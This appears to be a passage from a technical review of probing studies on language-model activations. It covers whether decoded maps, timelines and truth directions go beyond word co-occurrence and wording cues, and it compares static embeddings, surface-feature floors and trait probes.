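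$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

Two words that co-occur three times as often as expected by chance get an entry of 1, and two that co-occur half as often as expected get −0.67.

Each word now has a row of 25,000 numbers. The last step compresses the table by finding its eigenvectors, the patterns that together reproduce it, and keeping only the few hundred strongest. A word's vector records how much of each of these patterns its row contains. Word2Vec adjusts its vectors gradually instead of building the table, but the result is roughly the same.

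Cusco and Arequipa can get similar vectors even if they never appear together, because both rows have high entries for "Peru" and "Andes" and low ones for "fjord", and the compression keeps patterns that many words share. A probe that has learned the right output for Arequipa's vector will therefore give a similar output for Cusco's. Likewise, the names of people who died in the twelfth century appear near "crusade" and "bishop", and the names of people who died in the nineteenth appear near "railway".

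### Maps before language models

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, mapped 50 large US cities from newspaper text. They applied latent semantic analysis, a forerunner of Word2Vec, to samples of three to five million words from three American newspapers and computed the similarity of every pair of cities. A standard algorithm then placed similar cities close together on a plane, without using any coordinates. The layout's correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. As *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out, the layout didn't show which way was north. A probe avoids that problem because its training labels supply the orientation.

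The same approach works for fictional places. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that co-occurrences of city names in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predict the cities' positions in Middle-earth.

In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) trained what would now count as a probe to predict facts about countries from Word2Vec vectors, and tested it on countries absent from the training data. Among the numeric attributes, it predicted latitude and longitude best, with a typical error of 7% of the ranking of countries, against 30% for always guessing the mean. It could also predict international calling codes (12% against 27%), because the codes follow geography. It could not predict the numeric country codes from the standards body ISO, which are assigned in roughly alphabetical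 order (26% against 23%). The calling codes show that a probe can decode a property simply because that property correlates with another.

When the Llama-2 maps appeared in 2023, the newsletter post *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* called them unsurprising given this history and asked for earlier models as baselines. Gurnee and Tegmark had not tested static embeddings on their own data.

### Static vectors on the Llama-2 datasets

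Barenholtz ran that comparison on two of the six datasets, world places and historical figures, with the original splits and the same kind of probe, but replaced each name's activation with the average of the static vectors of its words. GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. Llama-2-7B activations gave 0.87 on coordinates and 0.78 on year of death, close to the published values, and Pythia-2.8B activations gave 0.74 and 0.70. An earlier version of the paper also analysed 272 cities, but the current one drops that analysis.

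Averaged word vectors thus do no better than the spelling baselines of 0.61 and 0.60 that Garg found for the same datasets. The comparison is rough, since Garg scored every name and could choose among three kinds of predictor, while Barenholtz had to leave out names with no known word. An averaged vector also carries information about which words a name contains, and "San" is a clue to location whatever words usually appear near it. These scores alone therefore can't show how much comes from the words' usual neighbours.

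Wikipedia2Vec provides a second, more informative kind of static vector. It gives every Wikipedia article its own vector, fitted to predict both the words around links to the article and which other articles it is linked with. Lima in Peru and Lima in Ohio therefore get separate vectors, and the fitting does not directly use the letters of the name. The table compares all the representations on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

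| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places (km) | R², year of death | Median error, figures (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
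| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

By R², the entity vectors match Pythia on places and beat it on year of death, where they are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2. The language models do better on median error. Pythia's median error on places is less than half that of the entity vectors, even though their R² is the same. R² is based on squared errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent lowers it a lot. Pythia is usually much closer to the right place but must also make more very large errors. Both measures matter when judging whether a model contains a map. Even Llama-2's median error of 758 km is greater than the distance from Lima to Cusco.

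Most of the language models' lead over averaged word vectors comes from what their layers compute. Combining the tokens of a name doesn't explain the lead, because averaging a model's own input embeddings over all the tokens gave an R² of only 0.52 to 0.60. The size of the probe's input doesn't explain it either. The probe gets thousands of numbers from an activation and only 300 from a static vector, but cutting Llama-2's activations down to 300 numbers lowered R² by just 0.01 to 0.02.

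To see what a probe on static vectors might pick up, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to a place's name correlates with the place's coordinates. The vectors for places farther east were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the vectors for places farther west were closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue". Southern places had vectors closer to those for "mozambican" and "dengue". None of these words gives a place's coordinates, but some of the correlations were as high as 0.45.

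### Order within countries and centuries

Barenholtz argues that language models outperform static embeddings mostly by sorting items into the right group. The country averages described earlier come close to a perfect R², and a predictor given each person's century of death reaches 1.00. Richer word associations should improve this sorting, because texts about places in the same country share so much vocabulary. A map should also put places in the right order within a country.

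To measure that, Barenholtz subtracted each group's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. A predictor that uses only the group would score 0. Every representation had a low correlation, but this is hard to interpret without knowing what a real map or timeline would score.

Suppose the activations contain a smooth map in which borders play no role, and the probe's errors are equally large everywhere. Let *w* be the share of the variance that lies within groups, about 0.04 for latitude, 0.03 for longitude and 0.004 for year of death. For a well-fitted probe, the expected correlation within groups is then

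$$r = \sqrt{\frac{wR^2}{wR^2 + 1 - R^2}}$$

The table sets this expectation beside what Barenholtz measured.

| Representation | Latitude: expected | Latitude: measured | Longitude: expected | Longitude: measured | Year of death: expected | Year of death: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
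| Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The measured values for year of death are what an imprecise timeline would produce. The dates span nearly 2,800 years, and a timeline with typical errors of about 100 years will order people poorly within a single century. The test therefore can't distinguish a timeline from a set of century labels. It can make the equivalent distinction for places, and the result favours Barenholtz, because all three representations order places within countries less well than a smooth map of the same overall accuracy would.

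Llama-2 has a large lead at the intermediate scale, within continents, where its predictions correlate with true latitude at 0.80, compared with 0.64 for Pythia and 0.33 for GloVe. Most of this could still come from knowing the country, since the country averages reach 0.92.

Barenholtz also removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the static vectors, then retrained the probe. Its R² on coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same total variance barely changed it. Most of the information the probe uses is therefore also in the static vectors, but that information could just be which country each place is in.

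Removing everything predictable from the country label lowered R² to 0.01 or less, but this would happen even if the activations encoded a true map. The procedure in effect subtracts each country's average activation, which removes the country's position along with its label. A probe on what remains can explain at most the 3% or 4% of variance that lies within countries.

The order within countries is the informative part, and Llama-2's correlations for it rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had evidently used its weights to tell countries apart and left information about finer position unused. Removing the rest of the static structure as well lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. This is the best evidence in the study that Llama-2's activations contain information about location beyond country labels and averaged word vectors.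 Barenholtz did not run this test with the entity vectors, which might account for more of that information.

### Whole continents and periods left out

Barenholtz then used stricter group holdouts than Gurnee and Tegmark, leaving out one of five continents at a time, or one of five periods with equal numbers of deaths. The table gives R² over all the held-out predictions.

| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
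|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

On places, every representation did worse than guessing the mean. When the Americas were left out of the training data, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, about the difference between Dallas and Iran. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe did fairly well when only one country was left out. A probe that relies on regional features would produce both results, because a missing continent has fewer neighbours in the training data than a missing country.

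This doesn't prove that the activations lack a worldwide coordinate, because features that separate Europe from Asia may lower the probe's training error just as much as a direction that continues across the Atlantic would.

On dates, the language models' scores stayed above zero, while the static vectors' scores didn't. For the three middle periods, Llama-2's median errors were 97 to 133 years, compared with 156 to 183 for GloVe. For the earliest period, where the probe has to extrapolate, Llama-2's error was 509 years.

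### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same baseline to two claims about internal states. Tagliabue and colleagues reported that a direction in the activations of 25 models separates sentences about pain from matched controls, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 on new sentences. Averaged static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88. They only weakly separated pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), a distinction the models could make. Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories that never name the emotion. Those stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 that another model had written to the same instructions. Static vectors identified the correct emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the new stories, compared with 8% for guessing. This is possible because stories about grief share vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears.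 Both studies also report effects on the models' behaviour, which a static baseline can't test.

### Why co-occurrence produces circles and maps

Karkada and colleagues show mathematically why static vectors have this geometry. Suppose that how strongly two months co-occur depends only on the gap between them, so that January goes with February as June goes with July. In the part of the table that covers the months, each row is then the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves are the strongest, and the two slowest are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year. Month *m* therefore gets the coordinates

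$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\; \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

up to a common scale, and the twelve months lie on a circle. Years and places don't wrap around, which changes the frequencies, but the vectors are still made of waves.

A linear probe can turn waves back into a coordinate. In the simplest case, for positions *x* between −1 and 1,

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right)$$

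If the positions are evenly spread, the first wave alone gives an R² of 0.61 and the first five give 0.89. Waves would therefore explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probe needed only a few directions for a rough order but many more for exact coordinates. They might also explain why the continent holdouts failed, since a sum of waves fitted to one stretch of the line can be very inaccurate outside it.

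The predictions agreed well with both the Wikipedia vectors and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, for months and for the years from 1700 to 2020. For the US states, the agreement was more qualitative. Two of the departures from the predictions reflect the text itself. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them. In Gemma, the strongest pattern among the states was whether the name has two tokens, as in "New York". Karkada and colleagues left this pattern out of their maps.

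They also deleted all information about how often months occur with each other, by setting those entries of the table to chance level. The months' vectors still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs with December whether or not December ever appears near January. Ten such words were enough to restore the order of the months. By contrast, *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, an earlier study of cities, found that traditional word-vector models needed the city names themselves to occur together.

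Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the mathematics to other symmetries, including positions on a sphere. They partly recovered the positions of stars and other objects in the sky from four astronomy books totalling 131,000 tokens. The average cosine between an object's recovered and true direction was 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. This is a favourable case, because they chose the books for being guides to the stars. Activations from five of seven language models showed the same family of patterns more clearly.

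### From static vectors to "no world model"

These results invite an argument against reading Gurnee and Tegmark's maps as evidence of a world model:

1. Static vectors support much of the same decoding.
2. Static vectors contain only associations between words, so they are not a world model.
3. What a language model adds is better sorting of the same kind, which richer associations could supply.
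4. Therefore, successful decoding is no evidence that a language model has a world model.

Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding, even for new names, doesn't by itself distinguish a world model from word associations. This is a weaker claim than step 4, and Barenholtz leaves open whether language models have world models.

How much of the decoding static vectors support depends on which vectors count. Averaged word vectors explain about half the variance, and the higher scores of 0.79 and 0.80 come from vectors already tied to the right entity. A transformer that receives "Lima" must resolve which Lima is meant. With the same corpus and algorithm, switching from averaged words to entity vectors raised R² by 0.13 to 0.18, so supplying the identity helps considerably. Barenholtz accepts this and calls the entity vectors an existence proof rather than a fair competitor. The entity vectors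 also benefit from coming from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Their training uses links between articles, which human editors chose and which often connect a town to its region, so they draw on more information than word co-occurrence in ordinary prose.

Still, identifying which Lima a text means is different from knowing where Lima is. If a model identifies the city and then retrieves its usual associations, a probe can find the latitude from them without any further geography in the model. The identity objection limits what the entity vectors show about transformers, but it doesn't make a high probe score evidence of a map.

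The second premise is the most disputed. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *There is a globe in your LLM*, the writer Gwern notes that the finding has two possible interpretations. If Word2Vec obviously has no world model, then recovering geography from a language model shows nothing special. But one could equally conclude that Word2Vec has learned a little about the world.

Karkada and colleagues show that counting pairs of words is enough to produce circles, timelines and rough maps, so finding one in a language model is no sign of anything more sophisticated. This supports Barenholtz, but the deletion experiment undermines the idea that such vectors are just superficial statistics. The circle survives because a single hidden variable, the time of year, affects how often hundreds of words occur, and the compression recovers that variable. Something similar must hold for Middle-earth,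 where the text follows Tolkien's map, so structure learned from text can be the structure of whatever the text describes.

Whether a static vector then represents latitude depends on what else representation requires. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match between internal states and the world is easy to find, because almost any structure matches something. Like Yetman, Williams requires the system to exploit the match, so that its success at some task depends on how well the structure fits the world. Otherwise, a match with geography might be a side effect of a match with language, which itself mirrors geography. Williams imagines that Poland quietly moves its capital to Kraków while most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" would then be wrong about Poland but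 would still predict the next word correctly, which is all that initial training rewards. By this standard, a static vector on its own doesn't represent latitude, and we can't say that an activation does until someone shows that the model uses the match.

Whether word association is a confound therefore depends on the claim. Activations can contain information arranged like a map even if static vectors have the same arrangement, which shows only that it doesn't take a language model to produce it. But Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether a language model goes beyond the statistics of words to something more coherent. If static vectors do as well as the model's activations, word association is a rival explanation for the model's result.

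The third premise holds up less well for places than Barenholtz's summary suggests. Sorting by country accounts for most of the gain in R², but Llama-2's median error is less than a third of the entity vectors', and its activations contain an order within countries that GloVe mostly lacks. Richer word associations might also produce that order, since a town's name appears in text near the names of nearby towns and rivers, and Barenholtz says the comparisons can't fully separate the two possibilities. For dates, the within-century test is too coarse to count for or against the premise.

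The largest model in the comparison is Llama-2-7B, which was released in 2023 and is small by current standards. Gurnee and Tegmark's R² on world places was only slightly higher for Llama-2-70B, but R² was already near its maximum, so even a large gain in local precision would barely raise it. Median error and the order of places within countries would be better measures for a current model. Nobody has yet shown that larger models still fail when a whole continent is missing from the probe's training data.

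Step 4 is therefore too strong. Decoding is evidence for more than word association to the extent that it beats a good static baseline, and Llama-2-7B does beat one on places. Yet researchers still infer more than word association from scores without such a baseline. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, built a time axis from commercial text embeddings by subtracting late texts from early ones, and ordered presidential speeches and news along it. They present the result as support for the view that language models form models of time and space. For the news, their control is an axis built from randomly chosen days, which should give a correlation near zero. This control guards against chance, but an axis that tracked only changing vocabulary, such as the names of whoever was in office, would pass it.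 Repeating the test with averaged static vectors of the same texts would take little compute and show how much of the order comes from the words.

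## Phrasing: truth and user traits read from wording

Phrasing should be easier to separate from the property being probed than an entity's name is. A researcher can state one fact in many ways and pair almost any wording with a true or a false claim, but can't change Lima's latitude. In many published datasets, however, the answer can still be predicted from the wording.

The truth of a statement is the best-studied case. It is a world-state variable because it depends on the things the statement describes. For example, "Lima is in Peru" is true because of where Lima is.

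Wording can correlate with truth in several ways. If a researcher makes the false statements by inserting "not" into true ones, a probe can predict the label from that word alone. In comparisons such as "Ninety-one is larger than twelve", words for large numbers tend to come first in true statements and second in false ones. When true and false statements follow different templates, a probe can learn to recognise the template. Topic vocabulary can also predict the label if, for example, most of a dataset's claims about medicine are false.

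### Truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to avoid these problems by using short, uncontroversial statements that follow one template per dataset, such as "The city of X is in Y" or "The Spanish word X means Y". They used Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

To choose where to probe, the researchers gave the model a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". One group of replacements that moved the answer towards "TRUE" was at the statement's last word and full stop, and the researchers probed the full stop. At the last word, the strongest pattern sometimes reflected the word itself, with all the statements ending in "China" forming one cluster, whether true or false.

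In the two larger models, true and false statements separated clearly along the two directions in which the activations vary most. In the smallest model, number comparisons clustered by surface features such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

Their simplest probe takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts that of the false ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

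It calls a new statement true if its activation, measured from the overall mean, points more along θ than against it.

### Negation and probable text

Two earlier kinds of truth probe had already shown problems with phrasing. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested an unsupervised method by Burns and colleagues and a small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled statements. The language model they probed was LLaMA 30b, according to their forum summary, *still no lie detector for llms*. Both methods failed to generalise "in very basic ways". In particular, the neural network failed on negated versions of the statements it had learned from.

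A simple model shows how this can happen. Let *T* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let *S* be +1 if the city and the country go together and −1 if they don't, whatever the sentence claims about them. If the activations encode both, a probe's output can be

$$aT + bS$$

In statements without "not", *S* equals *T*, so the output is (*a* + *b*)*T* and the probe classifies every statement correctly for any positive *a* and *b*. In negated statements, *S* equals −*T*, so the output is (*a* − *b*)*T*. The probe then classifies every negated statement correctly if *a* is larger and incorrectly if *b* is larger.

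The remedy is a crossed design, in which each wording occurs equally often with each label. If every city and country pair appears once with "not" and once without, *S* no longer predicts *T*, so training no longer favours *S*. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on statements together with their opposites generalised better. For the city statements, most of the improvement was on other negated statements.

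Two candidates for *S* are close association and the probability of the text. In Llama-2-70B, the probability of a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish translations. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

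To check whether probability explained the truth probes' results, other probes were trained on text that makes no factual claim and ends in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token. These probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tend to be false. Probability therefore can't account for the truth probes' success on negated statements.

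Text probability remains a possible explanation for some of Marks and Tegmark's other evidence. They added each probe's direction to the activations while the model judged Spanish translations, and scored the effect from 0 (none) to 1 (the model treats a false statement as confidently as a true one, or the reverse). In the 13B model, the direction trained on city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements look true and 0.97 for making true statements look false. The direction trained on probable and improbable text still scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability nearly coincide in those translations, so the experiment can't fully separate them.

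Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements also cannot separate truth from what is commonly believed. Levinstein and Herrmann go further, arguing that, for conceptual reasons, the two methods they tested are unlikely to find language models' beliefs even if the models have them.

### An irrelevant word captures an unsupervised probe

Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search, does without truth labels. For each yes-or-no question, it takes the activations for the question answered "yes" (*x*⁺) and answered "no" (*x*⁻), and trains a probe *p* to minimise

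$$\big(p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is correct. The second stops the probe from answering one half every time. The hope is that a model's knowledge is the feature that best fits this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can fit the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss as well as truth does. For any yes-or-no property *h* of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal, setting *p*(*x*⁺) to *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) to 1 − *h* makes both the consistency and confidence terms zero.

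They then showed that this happens in practice. In one test, they added one of two irrelevant words at random to each prompt. The method produced a classifier that identified the added word instead of the correct answer. They conclude that such methods find whatever feature of the activations is most prominent.

A supervised probe is safer here, because a word added at random doesn't predict the labels and so gets little weight. But labels don't prevent the probe from relying on a prominent feature that correlates with truth in the training data.

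Farquhar and colleagues expected that distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates would remain one such problem. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, have since tested eight published probes on characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Their dataset has 8,916 responses from three models. Many of the probes failed, particularly at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers under the same character's prompt, where recognising the prompt doesn't help. They recommend training data in which truth doesn't correlate with confounding concepts.

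### How well wording alone predicts truth

Garg measured the wording floor for eleven of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, using short sequences of words and characters from each statement. On seven of them, including the city statements and their negations, the floor was between 0.45 and 0.56, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

Two more were somewhat higher. Spanish translations reached 0.65, but the interval is wide (0.52 to 0.76) because there are only 354 statements. A set of miscellaneous claims reached 0.62, with an interval of 0.59 to 0.65, so some of those labels can be predicted from wording.

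The number comparisons are the two sets mentioned earlier, with floors of 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than". A linear classifier on words and word pairs could reach most of this accuracy using only the tens. Each tens word, such as "sixty", adds its value to the score, and the pair "than seventy" subtracts twice seventy, which marks seventy as the second number. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" then gets 60 + 70 − 140 = −10, so the classifier labels it false. When the tens are equal, pairs such as "one is" can identify the first number's units in the same way. Such a classifier learns the order of the number words from the labels, without a language model. A probe trained and tested on these comparisons could therefore score 0.99 without revealing anything about the model.

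This approach does poorly on city statements because their truth depends on whether the city and country match. As in Levy and colleagues' algebra, a linear rule that weighs each word separately has no term for that match. Garg's floor doesn't use static embeddings, though. A predictor that compared the vectors for "Paris" and "France" would probably do much better than chance on city statements, so a near-chance floor rules out phrasing as an explanation but not word co-occurrence.

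Transfer between datasets is a stronger test because wording cues from one dataset often don't work in another. The table gives accuracies for Marks and Tegmark's simplest probe, the difference of averages.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
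| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top two rows, the probes are nearly perfect, while the floor set by wording alone is at chance. That floor is unsurprising because number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary share so few words, so the evidence comes from the probes' accuracy.

The negated translations are the more convincing test, because a probe that detected probable text would get most of them wrong, but these probes got 96% and 99% right. The probes must at least combine whether two words match with whether the sentence contains "not", which for statements this simple amounts to determining whether the statement is true.

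A model may develop a direction that tracks truth because it helps predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text that grouped true statements with true ones and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which improved its predictions of later words. The researchers found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. If they are right, text statistics can produce a direction that tracks truth, so showing that a representation comes from text statistics doesn't show that it is an artefact of wording.

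### Why a floor can fall below chance

The bottom two rows of the table have floors below 0.50. A predictor that has learned nothing useful scores about 0.50, while one that scores 0.00 gets every answer backwards, so reversing its answers would give an accuracy of 1.00. The rule for "larger than" gives "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four" the same −10 as before and classifies it as false, although it is now true.

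The 0.35 for cities has a different cause. The predictor had memorised the labels of some city and country pairs during training. The negated statements repeat every pair with the opposite label, so the predictor got the memorised ones wrong in the test. A linear predictor that memorised less stayed near chance, at 0.47.

Garg doesn't compute *U*, the share of the headroom that a probe recovers, when cues have inverted like this. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, random guessing would recover half the headroom. It is more useful to compare the result with chance and with the direction of the floor's error. The 13B probe scored 0.07 on "smaller than", which suggests that it had learned something close to "the first number is big". This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that the two kinds of comparison separate in opposite directions in that model. In the 70B model they separate in the same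 direction, but the probe still scored only 0.55.

Using a larger model didn't reliably fix the negation problem either. When trained only on plain city statements, the 70B probe classified 37% of the negated ones correctly, compared with 75% for the 13B probe. In terms of the earlier formula, association outweighed truth in the larger model's probe. Adding negated city statements to the training data removes the ambiguity between truth and association, which is why accuracy is so much higher in the second row of the table than in the third.

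### Truth probes on unfamiliar wording

When a probe fails on new wording, it may have learned the wrong direction, or the model may no longer distinguish true from false. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, isolated the second possibility by retraining the probes on altered statements.

They tested ten models from four families on four datasets. Their alterations were one to five random typos, stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, negation, word order in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine translation into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar a text of *N* tokens is to a model, they used perplexity:

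$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\Big)$$

Here *P* is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. High perplexity means the model predicted the text badly. For one model with public training data, the versions of statements that had higher perplexity also tended to contain sequences that were rarer in that data (correlation of −0.69).

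Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true and false statements in their original form. AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of that fall for a small neural network probe, where a more negative value means a faster fall.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
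| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

Haller and colleagues describe the slopes as standardised. With one predictor and both variables standardised, a slope equals the correlation and can't go below −1, so these slopes must be on another scale and can't be read directly as points of AUROC. Comparing slopes between model sizes is also risky. A larger model usually assigns the same altered text a lower perplexity, and if perplexity rises less, the same loss of AUROC gives a steeper slope.

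The flat slopes for Gemma are ambiguous too. Linear probes on the two Gemma models had a slope of 0.00, with a standard error of 0.00, in seven of eight cases. This could mean that the representations are robust, or that the probes never learned the task and so their performance had little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for the second reason, because its probe started at only 0.59.

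Negation barely reduced probe performance once the probes had trained on negated statements. Haller and colleagues infer that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found comes from the trained probe rather than the model's representations. Translation reduced performance more than the translated statements' perplexity would predict, so unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, doesn't fully explain the drop.

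Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on a superficial resemblance to their training data to tell true from false. The results show that truth is harder to decode when text takes an unusual form, but not that the original probes relied on wording. Five typos in a short sentence can make a name unrecognisable, and a model that can't identify the city can't judge the claim, however well it represents truth. Natural paraphrases would avoid this problem, but Haller and colleagues note that these are hard to generate reliably.

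### Paraphrases and fine-tuned models

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, tested a direction on paraphrased questions. Its AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 on the original questions to between 0.52 and 0.59 on the paraphrases. The drop was similar whether the paraphrasing replaced words, changed the sentence structure, or translated the question into another language and back.

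The models in this study were unusual, however. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models (1.4 to 9 billion parameters), one on correct answers and one on plausible but incorrect answers, and the probe separated the activations of one copy from those of the other. Before fine-tuning, the best scores for separating correct from incorrect answers were only 0.72 to 0.84, so most of the near-perfect separation came from the fine-tuning.

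Some of the difference that a probe detects between the honest and dishonest copies may have nothing to do with honesty. Zolfaghari also fine-tuned two control copies on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell these apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction separating the controls barely overlapped with the honesty direction, which Zolfaghari takes as evidence that the two signals are largely distinct. But any two rounds of fine-tuning could leave their own arbitrary difference, so the honest and dishonest copies might also differ arbitrarily, along a different direction.

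The same direction transferred to MMLU, a set of exam questions, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00, which makes the paraphrase test harder to interpret. The MMLU questions differ from the original ones in both wording and content, so a direction tied to the original phrasing should have failed on them too. Something other than phrasing probably changed between the two tests. The paraphrase result is a reason to include paraphrases when testing a probe, but it is weak evidence about truth directions in ordinary models.

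### User traits in role-played conversations

Wording is a more serious problem for probes that predict a user's traits. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and displayed the predictions next to the chat. They presented the probes' accuracy as evidence that the chatbot builds an internal model of its user.

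In the synthetic training conversations, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users with a given trait, with 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per trait. Garg trained a classifier on short sequences of words and characters from the same conversations. In the table, the reading probes use activations recorded after prompting the model about the user. The control probes, which Chen and colleagues used for steering, use activations from the end of the user's message.

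| Trait | Most common class | Wording floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Floor, trained on GPT-3.5 and tested on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89 to 0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | not available |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95 to 0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

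Every reading probe scores within the floor's interval, and every control probe scores below the floor. The user's turns alone give a floor of 0.91 to 0.98, so the cues are in what the role-played user writes. The last column shows that some of these cues are specific to the chatbot that wrote the conversation rather than to the trait. A classifier that learned to recognize women played by GPT-3.5 does considerably worse on women played by Llama.

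The probes' accuracy can't confirm or refute the claim that the language model represents the user internally because, as Garg points out, the conversations were meant to reveal the trait. With a floor of 0.98, even a perfect representation of the user's age could add only 0.02.

Chen and colleagues' study of real users gives some reason for doubt. Accuracy rose steadily over the conversation for men but improved little for women, whose gender and education the probes often misclassified. This could happen if the probes had learned how chatbots imitate women, but it could also happen if the probes were good and the model guessed poorly about its users. Chen and colleagues planned to repeat the study with a broader sample.

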